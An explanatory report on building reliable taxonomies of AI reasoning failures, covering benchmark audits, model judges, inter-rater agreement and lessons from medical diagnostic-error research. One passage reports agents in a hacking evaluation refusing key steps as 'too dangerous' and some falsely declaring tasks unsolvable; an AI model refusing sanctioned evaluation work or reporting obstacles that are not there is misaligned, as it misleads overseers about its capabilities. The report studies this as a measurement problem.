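# Building reliable taxonomies of AI reasoning failures from expert review

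## What a failure taxonomy is for and what makes one reliable

A failure taxonomy is a defined set of categories for the ways an AI model's reasoning goes wrong. Someone reads the record of a failed attempt, decides which category fits, and adds it to a count. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code and, as agents, operate software over many steps. Developers test them on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The result is usually an accuracy score, the share of tasks the model got right.

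An accuracy score carries no information about why the model failed on the rest. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, point out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from a formatting slip, a miscalculation or a fault in the dataset as well as from weak reasoning. They had a language model diagnose about 7,000 failures, a sample from 83 models on 35 datasets, and grouped the diagnoses into 17 categories. On three benchmarks with a reputation for demanding hard reasoning, about 44% of the errors looked more technical: models miscounted, miscalculated or left out something that the question required. (Whether a miscount is a failure of reasoning is partly a matter of definition, and a taxonomy has to settle it one way or the other.)

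### What people do with the categories

The most direct use of a failure taxonomy is to help developers choose the right fix. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, and traced 73% of the wrong answers to misperceived images, where models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Letting the model reason for longer, a common remedy for wrong answers, raised the consistent success of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3.1 on visual questions. A developer who had only the total score could use a lot of computing power on the wrong remedy.

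The 73% figure has a weakness because a language model assigned the causes and people only spot-checked them. A second model, from a different company, picked the same cause in 84% of cases, but two models can agree because they misread a case in the same way.

Categories also help people choose between models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared two older Google models and found that the stronger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, made far fewer calculation errors and left fewer arguments incomplete than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The difference in calculation errors matters much more to a customer who needs calculations than to one who needs prose. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI on accounting work, has a taxonomy that its developers built with accounting experts. Reasoning failures were the largest group for all three models compared, at 59% of failures for Muse Spark 1.1, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79%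 for Claude Fable 5. But each model contributed only 22 to 28 labelled failures, so changing one label moves a model's share by about four points. The analysis also separated limits of the models from faults in the harness, the software that runs a model through its tasks, and attributed just over half of the failures largely to the models.

Sometimes a model fails a problem because the test is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 coding problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had faulty tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench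 Pro, and later audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at about 30% and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests rejected good solutions, and others checked so little that incomplete ones passed. If a taxonomy has no category for faulty tests, reviewers will attribute the failures they cause to the model's reasoning.

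Understanding failures also matters for judging risk. OpenAI uses benchmark results in its decisions about releasing models, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. A low score can mislead as badly as a high one. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, describes a hacking test on which models did unexpectedly badly. When the researchers read the records, they found that agents had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous". A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill to hack, but anyone who read only the score could have concluded that the models lacked it.

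### One wrong answer, three fair labels

In an invented example, a school receives 12 boxes of 20 pencils, and rain ruins one box. A model must work out how many pencils the school can hand out. The correct answer is 220. The model writes that the ruined box must not count, but then multiplies 12 by 20 and answers 240.

Three people could read this and reasonably disagree about what went wrong. One might call it a dropped condition, because the model wrote that the box must not count and then counted it. Another might call it a calculation error, because the working needed either 11 × 20 or a subtraction of 20 at the end, and has neither. The third might call it a premature conclusion, because 240 is a correct intermediate result, the size of the whole delivery, and the model stopped one step too soon.

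The model's written steps, from the remark about the ruined box to the final 240, form its *reasoning trace*. For an agent, the trace also includes its tool calls. The *answer key* is the reference answer that evaluators use to mark the model's answer, in this case 220. A *reviewer* is a person who reads traces and assigns labels, and a *label* is one category assigned to a trace or to a step in it. Reviewers work from a *codebook*, a set of written definitions, examples and decision rules. A language model that assigns labels in place of a reviewer is a *model judge*. A codebook could settle the pencil case with one rule, for instance that "dropped condition" takes precedence whenever a condition is stated in the trace but is not applied in the later working. Another codebook could have the opposite rule, and either would help reviewers agree as long as they all followed it.

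Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used a model judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to sort the errors of twelve models on school word problems in eleven languages. The study focused on one category of failure, in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. Half of all failures showed evidence of more than one category, but the procedure kept only the first that matched. When Beesetty swapped the order of two checks, the most common failure changed in eleven of the twelve models. Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the traces. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), but kappa was 0.09 on whether the model had noticed something and dropped it.

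### Agreement and correctness

*Reliability* is the degree to which independent reviewers give the same cases the same labels, and *validity* is the degree to which a label describes what it is meant to describe. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) find that teams who label data rely heavily on agreement, partly because it is easy to calculate. Several of the researchers they interviewed did so even though they knew that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels.

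Reviewers can all agree on a wrong label. Suppose the rule in the pencil codebook were to assign "dropped condition" whenever a problem contains a condition and the answer is wrong. Three reviewers following this rule would agree on every trace, so reliability would be perfect. But they would also assign "dropped condition" when a model correctly left out the ruined box and then miscalculated 11 × 20 as 210.

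A gap in what the reviewers see can have the same effect. If their copy of the trace omitted a last line that subtracted 20 and reached 220, all three might agree on "premature conclusion" even though the model had finished. Beesetty had a milder version of this problem. The review documents cut long traces at about 4,000 characters, and in two cases a reviewer reported no final answer when the full text contained one.

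Two panels of reviewers can each be internally consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels of people who rated the same items, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The same automated judge agreed strongly with one panel but was uncorrelated with the other. The comparison covers a single dataset and does not establish which panel, if either, was right.

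Faults in a test can also produce false labels. In the English text of one of Beesetty's word problems, each of a man's dogs had 13 puppies "with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the correct percentage of spotted puppies from 89%, the figure in the answer key, to 11%. Models that read the Bengali text answered 11%. The model judge was told to mark against the answer key, and it recorded a noticed-and-dropped detail in 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese traces. Two rounds of native speakers recorded it in only 4 and 8 of those traces, so most of the reasoning failures the judge recorded were due to the translation.

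The opposite problem is a category that describes a real failure but is defined too loosely for reviewers to apply consistently. Models do drop conditions, but suppose another trace for the pencil problem never mentions the ruined box and simply answers 240. This trace qualifies if "dropped condition" means that the model ignored a condition, but not if the model must first have noted it. If the codebook contains only the words "dropped condition", reviewers have to choose between these readings, and careful reviewers will disagree. Their disagreement is a reason to rewrite the definition, but it is weak evidence about whether the failure exists.

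Beesetty's study offers some evidence that wording of this kind matters. A second set of native speakers, who did not see the first set's labels, labelled the 142 traces whose answers the first set had judged wrong. Where both sets gave a definite answer, they agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Beesetty then gave the model judge the reviewers' instructions word for word. On the traces where the judge gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The judge's original instructions had differed in four ways, including that they also covered details the model had invented and had no worked example. The experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. Both sets of reviewers had also read the same worked example, so they may have shared a narrow reading of the category. Even so, changing the instructions closed most of the gap between the judge and the reviewers,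 which suggests the low initial agreement was not proof that the category was unworkable.

Better definitions cannot settle every case. If the pencil trace contained only the number 240, a reviewer could not tell a dropped condition from a premature conclusion, however precise the codebook. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, a lack of information in the data, and distinguish it from ambiguity, a lack of information in the instructions. An ambiguous category needs a clearer rule, while an impossible case needs a fuller trace or should be removed from the set. Harvey and colleagues also cite research on managers of labelling projects who blamed low agreement on careless workers and rejected their work, which fixes neither problem.

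### The order of the work

Building a taxonomy that avoids these traps takes six steps, roughly in this order:

1. Decide what to label. In the pencil case this could be the whole trace or the single line with the multiplication, and either a visible error (the model used 12 where 11 belonged) or a guess at its cause.
2. Select and prepare the cases. This is the time to check the answer key, the wording of the problem and the completeness of each trace.
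3. Write the codebook, starting from what experts notice in real traces.
4. Measure agreement, by having reviewers label the same traces independently.
5. Scale up to more traces than people can read, usually with a model judge, and compare its labels with the reviewers' first.
6. Test whether the labels are useful for the purpose that prompted the work, such as repairing a system or choosing between two models.

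Dubois and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for analysing AI records in general. Researchers first define the purpose of the analysis, then read some records by hand before automating anything. They say researchers are often tempted to rush or skip this reading. In their hacking test, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, which became clear only when someone read the results. Researchers can also return to earlier steps. While checking their model judge, Dubois and colleagues found agents that gave up and declared the task unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this behaviour.

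Medicine is the natural comparison because physicians who review a diagnostic error also reconstruct someone's reasoning after a bad outcome. The record may not contain what the diagnosing physician was thinking, as Zwaan and Singh (2015) note in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*. Medicine has also been checking its reviewers against one another for longer, and *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* describes low agreement between physicians as a consistent finding.

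## What physicians learned from coding diagnostic errors

When a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, reviewers usually have the patient's file and the test or autopsy that exposed the mistake, and sometimes a physician willing to discuss it. For about twenty years, many reviewers have explained such mistakes by naming a cognitive bias, a systematic tendency in judgement such as clinging to a first impression. The idea comes from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1970s that people judging under uncertainty rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that can produce predictable mistakes.

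### How bias became a standard explanation

In 2002 Pat Croskerry, a physician in Halifax, Canada, described a range of these biases in medicine, and later researchers have borrowed his definitions. Five of the biases in this literature matter most here, and they are easier to tell apart with a patient in mind. Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath after a weekend of moving house. The physician diagnoses a strained muscle and sends her home, but she has a blood clot in her lung.

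- *Anchoring* means locking on to a prominent feature early and failing to adjust when later findings point elsewhere. The physician hears about the heavy boxes, thinks of a strain, and sticks to it after her oxygen level comes back low.
- *Premature closure* means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The physician never asks what else could explain the pain.
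- *Search satisficing* means calling off a search once something has turned up. An X-ray shows a cracked rib, and the physician barely looks at the rest of the image.
- *Availability* means judging a diagnosis likely because it comes to mind easily. The physician has already treated two muscle strains that morning.
- *Confirmation bias* means looking for evidence that supports a diagnosis and neglecting evidence that could refute it. The physician presses on her chest to see whether the muscle hurts, but does not check her legs for the swelling that a clot can cause.

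A reviewer with only a brief file could argue for almost any of the five categories, which also overlap. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* (Crowley, Legowski and colleagues, 2012) gives premature closure as another name for satisficing. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (Croskerry and Campbell, 2021) counts the two separately, reporting ten instances of premature closure and nine of search satisficing across 30 cases. It puts the number of known biases at about 200, so many could overlap.

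In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors by internists, who treat adults for a broad range of illnesses. Researchers on both sides of the later argument still cite the study's numbers. The cases came from voluntary reports, quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. For each case, Graber and his colleagues reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the people involved, looking for anything that had contributed to the error. Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died.

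Seven of the 100 cases involved no fault. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Cognitive factors played a part in 74 of the 100 cases and system-related factors, such as poor communication or inefficient processes, in 65, so 46 cases must have had both. The most common cause was premature closure. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, at about 3% by Croskerry and Campbell's account. *How common are cognitive errors* (Chu, Xiao and Shah, 2018) reports a similar pattern in cases that emergency physicians at one hospital presented at meetings about things that had gone wrong. Reviewers blamed faulty synthesis of the information more often than a lack of knowledge.

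The figures made it natural to blame physicians' thinking, and premature closure in particular, even though Graber and colleagues studied only errors and so could not say how often physicians stop at the first plausible diagnosis and are right. Premature closure is also close to true by definition whenever a diagnosis is wrong, because anyone who settles on the wrong disease has stopped before reaching the right one, so we would expect it to rank near the top of the list.

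### One workup, two endings

If biases can be recognised in a physician's reasoning, physicians who know the biases well should find the same ones in the same case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested this in a web survey of 37 physicians. The participants were generalists who belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had more reason than most physicians to know the terms for these biases.

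Each physician read eight accounts of the steps a colleague had taken to reach a diagnosis and picked out the biases from a list. Half of the accounts ended by implying that the diagnosis was correct, and the other half by implying that it was wrong. The ending had no bearing on the steps that came before it.

The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending suggested a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it suggested a wrong one. They reported each bias on the list 73% to 125% more often when the ending suggested a wrong diagnosis. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so one physician's answer was almost no help in predicting another's.

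The doubling is the more reliable of these results, because a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with 37 participants. The researchers had deliberately left two diagnoses about equally likely in these cases, so a colleague who picked the wrong one was mostly unlucky, and the outcome revealed very little about how well he or she had reasoned. Reviewers therefore had little reason to find more faults after a wrong diagnosis, even though a wrong diagnosis is generally some evidence of bad reasoning.

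The same ambiguity makes the near-zero agreement look worse, because Zwaan and colleagues used vignettes in which no particular bias stood out. Physicians might well agree about a case written to illustrate anchoring, but the experiment included no such case for comparison. It also cannot show that biases are rare or harmless, since a physician can be biased without leaving any sign that a colleague would recognise. And because it used only eight cases and a few dozen generalists, the exact figures may not apply to other groups, such as radiologists or reviewers who have trained together on written rules. The experiment does undermine the common practice of giving an expert an unclear case and a list of biases, then treating the answer as a fact about the case.

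### How an outcome changes the view of what came before

Zwaan and colleagues attribute the doubling to *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it as more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated the effect with students in Israel, who read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in nineteenth-century Nepal. Some students estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Others first read that one of the outcomes had "really" happened. Fischhoff gave different groups different outcomes, so most of them were false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

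Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant. The passage on Nepal included a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated this as highly relevant, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it as rather irrelevant. Anyone who reads a long record of someone's reasoning has to make similar judgments about relevance throughout.

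Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The instruction hardly helped, as their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had never heard an outcome. Telling people to disregard the outcome therefore looks like a weak safeguard.

Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed replication also looked at symptoms of depression and describes its result in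 almost the same words, so the two may overlap. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's original setting is therefore uncertain. Studies of physicians judging medical care provide more direct evidence for reviewers of medical errors.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed the patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of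 the 21 pairs.

This result is related to hindsight bias but distinct from it, because the anaesthesiologists judged the quality of the care, not how foreseeable the injury had been. It is arguably more worrying for anyone who assigns fault, because the reviewers of both versions knew that something had gone wrong, and the severity of the harm alone changed their judgments.

Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, followed the shift as it happened in conversation. They asked groups of doctors in England and Wales to discuss a patient's risks, using a case adapted from a published homicide investigation. Halfway through, they revealed one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. The doctors still favoured the same treatment plans, but they read the case differently. Groups that heard about a homicide tended to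 point to passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Groups that heard of no incident judged the original plan much more kindly. The results are preliminary, with a sample of ten, and do not measure the size of the shift. But like Fischhoff's students with the British officers, the physicians chose the facts that fit the ending.

A case that Zwaan and Singh describe shows why hindsight bias is hard to avoid even in principle. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. The physician considered a blocked bowel, discussed it with her, and decided to try a constipation medicine first, which would spare her the radiation and cost of a scan. She came back the next day, and a scan showed a blocked bowel that needed surgery. If she had only been constipated, most people would have called the decision good practice. The experts who discussed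 the case thought the verdict should depend on how urgent and how likely a blockage had been on the first day. But people misjudge that likelihood once they know what the later scan showed.

### Missing knowledge or faulty thinking

Croskerry continues to defend case-by-case review. He and Campbell use a method they call the cognitive autopsy, in which a reviewer and the physician involved reconstruct what the physician was thinking at each point, and under what conditions. In 30 significant diagnostic failures they selected from two emergency departments, they identified 168 instances of 25 different biases, an average of 5.6 per case. Anchoring was the most common, with 16 instances, and tended to come early in the sequence, while confirmation bias tended to come late.

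Croskerry and Campbell found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. In one, a physician attributed a rash of small spots on a patient's head and neck to a dangerous blood infection, not knowing that prolonged vomiting can cause such a rash. They conclude that failing to apply knowledge because of bias is far more common and more harmful than lacking it.

They argue that experiments with written cases leave out the conditions in which physicians make mistakes. For example, fatigue contributed in seven instances among their 30 cases, and no web survey would have detected it. They also distinguish hindsight, which is learning from experience, from hindsight bias, which distorts our view of the past. They think an objective and knowledgeable reviewer can keep this distortion small.

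The complaint about written cases is a good one, but the reply about hindsight is weaker because Croskerry and Campbell did not test whether their reviewers kept the distortion small. Every case was a known failure, and they reported no comparison with correct diagnoses and no measure of agreement between reviewers. They call all of the biases "probable" because there is no tangible proof that any of them occurred.

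Several of the researchers who ran the two-endings experiment argue instead that gaps in knowledge deserve much more of the blame, and that teaching physicians to recognise biases does little good. In several experiments, physicians told to be thorough were no more accurate than physicians told to be quick, which is odd if errors come from hasty shortcuts. Accuracy did improve in other experiments, where physicians had to list the evidence for and against each diagnosis. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) adds that courses on reasoning and its pitfalls have made physicians more aware of biases but have largely failed to improve their diagnoses.

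Part of this dispute is about what counts as a knowledge deficit. A physician may never have learned about a disease, or may know it in detail and simply not think of it. Croskerry and Campbell count only the first as a knowledge deficit, and they point out that an earlier study combined the two when it found lack of knowledge to be a leading cause. The physician who missed the clot in the lung could fit either description. Two teams could therefore read much the same files and disagree, one reporting that missing knowledge is rare and the other that it is a main cause. Reviewing more cases would not settle the disagreement unless the teams first agreed on a definition and had some way to find out whether a physician who missed a disease had known enough to recognise it.

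### Defining a bias by recorded actions

Crowley and colleagues instead defined each bias as a sequence of actions that a computer could recognise. They asked 71 pathologists, from first-year trainees to newly qualified specialists, to diagnose skin diseases from digital microscope slides. The pathologists marked each finding on the slide, entered each diagnosis they were considering, and recorded a final answer. Software then searched the log of these actions for the sequences that defined each bias.

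The rule for search satisficing, for example, applied when a pathologist entered a hypothesis, accepted it as the final diagnosis without marking any finding in between, and closed the case with a wrong or incomplete answer. The rule for availability applied when a wrong diagnosis matched the correct diagnosis of both preceding cases. Before each set of slides, the pathologists studied the relevant diseases for 20 minutes so that the software would be less likely to classify errors caused by ignorance as bias.

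The pathologists completed 2,230 cases and got about two-thirds of them wrong. The software found at least one bias in 51.2% of the wrong cases and at least one heuristic in 21.0% of the correct ones. These two figures count different things, so they don't show that biased reasoning was more than twice as common when the diagnosis was wrong. Most of the rules for a bias require an incorrect diagnosis, so a correct case could hardly ever qualify. For correct cases, the software looked instead for heuristics, the harmless versions of the same shortcuts, and Crowley and colleagues had set out to define those for only two of the biases.

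Those two shortcuts, anchoring and representativeness, allow a better comparison. In anchoring, a pathologist forms a hypothesis early and then marks findings. The final diagnosis fitted the findings about as often as it did not (medians of 5.3% and 5.9% of cases). Representativeness, which in this study meant jumping from a single finding straight to a diagnosis, led to a correct answer almost four times as often as to a wrong one. A reviewer who saw only the errors would have classed it as a cause of failure without seeing that it usually worked.

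Software has the advantage of applying a rule the same way every time, but the rule may not capture the bias. A pathologist might repeat the previous diagnosis because it came to mind easily or because the slide really did look like the previous one, and the log would be identical. The rules also miss whatever the pathologist does not enter, such as a silent search of the slide for supporting evidence. The software found confirmation bias in only 0.7% of wrong diagnoses, whereas Croskerry and Campbell recorded it ten times in 30 cases. The two studies used different definitions as well as different kinds of cases, skin slides and emergency patients. Crowley and colleagues accept that their results depend on their definitions, which anyone can at least read and dispute.

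### Causing the bias on purpose

To find out whether an earlier case caused a physician's later mistake, we need to know what the physician would have diagnosed without seeing that case. Mamede and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment with 91 residents (physicians in specialist training) at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

A week before the test, each resident practised on one group of diseases, either causes of chronic diarrhoea or causes of jaundice. They compared similar diseases, listed the findings that distinguish them and checked their answers against experts'. On test day, in what looked like a separate study, each resident judged a few diagnoses, including either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. Everyone then diagnosed the same six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled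 hepatitis, but the correct diagnosis was always something else. Residents were randomly assigned both the group of diseases they practised on and which of the two diagnoses they judged before the six cases.

The results of Mamede and colleagues fall into four groups:

| Had practised on these diseases | Had just seen a look-alike | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Times residents wrongly named the look-alike disease, per three cases |
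|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| No | No | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Residents scored lowest (0.24) on diseases they had not practised when they had just been primed with a look-alike disease, and they named the look-alike more often. Without the priming, they scored 0.36 on unpractised diseases. With practice, the look-alike made almost no difference, and both scores were significantly higher than 0.24. Mamede and colleagues do not separately test the smaller gap between 0.24 and 0.36, which isolates the effect of the look-alike on residents without practice.

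This design can establish that availability causes errors, which neither an interview nor a log of clicks can do. It does so only for groups, however. Without practice, residents named the look-alike disease 0.60 times in three cases after seeing it, but they also named it 0.36 times when they had not seen it. On these figures, roughly 60% of such errors would have happened anyway. A reviewer who wrote "availability bias" next to every one of them would be wrong more often than right, even though the bias is real and the reviewer knows that the look-alike came first. (The 60% is a rough estimate, since it compares different residents.)

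The experiment also provides little evidence of how often availability causes errors in hospitals. The cases were written and difficult, and each resident was given a similar-looking case shortly before the test. Mamede and colleagues suspect that the effect could be larger in practice, where physicians may see several similar patients in a row and have to gather the information themselves.

### Lessons for other reviewers

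Reviewers can agree with each other because they know how a case turned out. Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers who wrote the twin anaesthetic cases. In a follow-up, pairs of reviewers independently judged the care in the same insurance claims. They agreed fairly well when the injury was permanent, but only slightly when it was temporary. They may have agreed more on permanent injuries because they shared a tendency to condemn care after a bad result. A team labelling AI reasoning failures runs the same risk if it measures agreement only on failures and reviewers can see the outcome. It should therefore plan how to hide the outcome before labelling starts.

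Reviewers also need to examine successes. Because Crowley and colleagues had correct diagnoses to compare with the wrong ones, they could see that anchoring ended in a correct diagnosis about as often as a wrong one. A pattern that is as common in good reasoning as in bad may still be worth recording, but it cannot explain much about why the bad reasoning failed.

It helps to record what happened separately from the suspected cause. In the case of the blood clot, a second reviewer can check "did not change the diagnosis after a low oxygen reading" against the file, while "anchoring" is a hypothesis about why it happened. Zwaan and Singh suggest that reviewers rate the strength of the evidence for an error instead of answering yes or no. They point to a six-point scale, from virtually no evidence to virtually certain, that researchers already use for harm caused by health care. The same scale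 would suit suspected causes. Reviewers of AI models can test such a hypothesis afterwards more easily than hospitals can, because they can run the same task many times with one detail changed.

Even a correct label may lead to the wrong fix. Labeling an error "availability bias" suggests teaching physicians about that bias, but such courses have mostly failed to reduce errors. Mamede and colleagues found that two hours of practice at telling similar diseases apart protected residents against availability bias, at least for a week.

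## Deciding what to label: visible errors or inferred causes

Reviewers who separate what happened from why it happened still have to choose how to describe what happened. In the pencil problem, the model wrote that the ruined box must not count, but still multiplied 12 boxes by 20 pencils and answered 240 instead of 220. A reviewer could describe this failure at four levels, each requiring more inference than the last.

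| Level | Label for the pencil trace | What the reviewer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | Answered 240 instead of 220 | A correct answer key |
| Wrong step | Multiplied by 12 where 11 belonged | A view of what that line was for |
| Missing step | Never subtracted the 20 ruined pencils | A full solution to compare with |
| Presumed cause | Forgot the condition, or stopped too early | A theory of how the model arrived at 240 |

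The outcome is the safest thing to label, but the label is no more informative than an accuracy score.

Either of the two middle levels could apply in this case. The line 12 × 20 is a wrong step if the model was calculating the final answer directly, but it is correct, with the subtraction missing, if the model was first calculating the size of the whole delivery. The trace doesn't show which it was doing, so reviewers can agree on every fact and still disagree about the label. A codebook can avoid this problem with a label that fits both readings, such as "states a condition that the answer does not reflect".

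Reviewers cannot determine the presumed cause in the same way, by reading carefully. The model may have failed to retain the condition, stopped too early, or followed a tendency to multiply whatever two numbers it finds, and the trace is consistent with all three. Each cause would need a different fix, so a wrong guess could lead to the wrong fix. The middle levels usually make the best main labels because a second reviewer can check them against the text and they still identify a place in the trace.

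### How much of the trace to label

Labelling the whole trace is quickest and works well for short traces. But in a trace of fifty steps, two reviewers can both choose "dropped condition" while thinking of different conditions, so their agreement is partly accidental. Asking reviewers to quote the text that supports their label exposes these mismatches with little extra work. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that write unfaithful summaries, required its model judge to supply such a quotation.

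Labelling every step gives the most detail but takes the most time, and it requires a rule for inherited errors. Suppose the pencil model had gone on to share 240 pencils among 24 pupils and given each 10. The division is correct but uses a wrong number, and reviewers need to know whether to count it as a second error.

A common compromise is to mark only the earliest error that mattered, often called the "decisive error". *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual definition, under which an error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. Reviewers who apply this definition have to predict the outcome of a run that nobody has seen, so they can't read the label directly off the transcript.

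Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 cases from Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of AI agents in which reviewers had marked the agent and step responsible. They considered the marked step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In five, the fault lay between two agents. One agent, for example, told another to click on a control that did not exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the marked step at all. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

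The uncertainty also distorts tests of model judges. GPT-5 picked the marked step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) puts the best accuracy on this collection at about 14% and takes it as a sign that model judges are unreliable at finding the responsible step. Some of that low accuracy is probably due to the labels.

Shah also argues that agents usually decide on a harmful action at a different step from the one where they carry it out. If an agent wrongly issues a refund, the refund is easy to find in the log, but the agent may have decided on it many steps earlier. For long traces, a workable approach is to split the run into attempts and, in each one, mark the earliest visible error that the model did not later correct. A separate test is then needed to determine which error was decisive.

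### One label or several

Giving each failure a single label makes the failures easy to count, and the shares add up to 100%. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) used a model judge to decide whether models' answers followed from their written reasoning. The judge worked through a list of checks in a fixed order and assigned the first category that matched, so that it wouldn't fall back on a familiar category when a rarer one fitted better. But when a trace has more than one fault, the counts partly reflect the order of the checks, as Beesetty showed by swapping two of them.

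Reviewers can instead answer yes or no for every category. This takes longer, and a thorough reviewer may tick three boxes where a hurried one ticks one. But an analyst can later reduce several labels to one by applying a priority rule, and cannot recover the other labels if reviewers recorded only one. Several labels are the better choice unless time is very short.

Severity needs its own scale, because the same error, dropping a condition, could leave a school 20 pencils short or give a patient the wrong dose. Reviewers should choose the category before they rate the severity. The anaesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' study judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent, and reviewers of AI traces may well do the same.

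An "unclear" option keeps reviewers from guessing, but some of their disagreement shifts to when to use it. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details in medical exam questions and asked two clinicians whether the original answer still held. The clinicians could also call a question ambiguous. They never both said the answer had clearly changed for any of the 197 questions, yet kappa across the three options was only 0.25, because one clinician called questions ambiguous much more readily. Asking reviewers why they chose "unclear" helps because it separates what Harvey and colleagues call impossible cases from ambiguous ones.

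### Bias labels on AI traces

The most ambitious attempt to apply medicine's bias labels to AI is a test called OncoRounds. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases written for the test. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the detailed genetic results. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

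Claude Opus 4.6 also judged reasoning errors for the 17 models with what the researchers considered full traces. Its list of errors, adapted from Croskerry, had the five biases from the chest-pain example and three "process errors": invented information, contradictions, and an overly broad set of possible diagnoses. Braitsch and colleagues left out incomplete workups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses because they measured these elsewhere, so most of the remaining categories were presumed causes. Claude found 93 errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations and rated 27 low in severity, 56 medium and 10 high. The researchers conclude that models fail through "the same cognitive biases that characterize novice clinicians".

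The judge had to assess each error by what the model knew at the time, not by the complete case. This rule is worth copying because it guards directly against hindsight bias, and few reviews of physicians have one as explicit.

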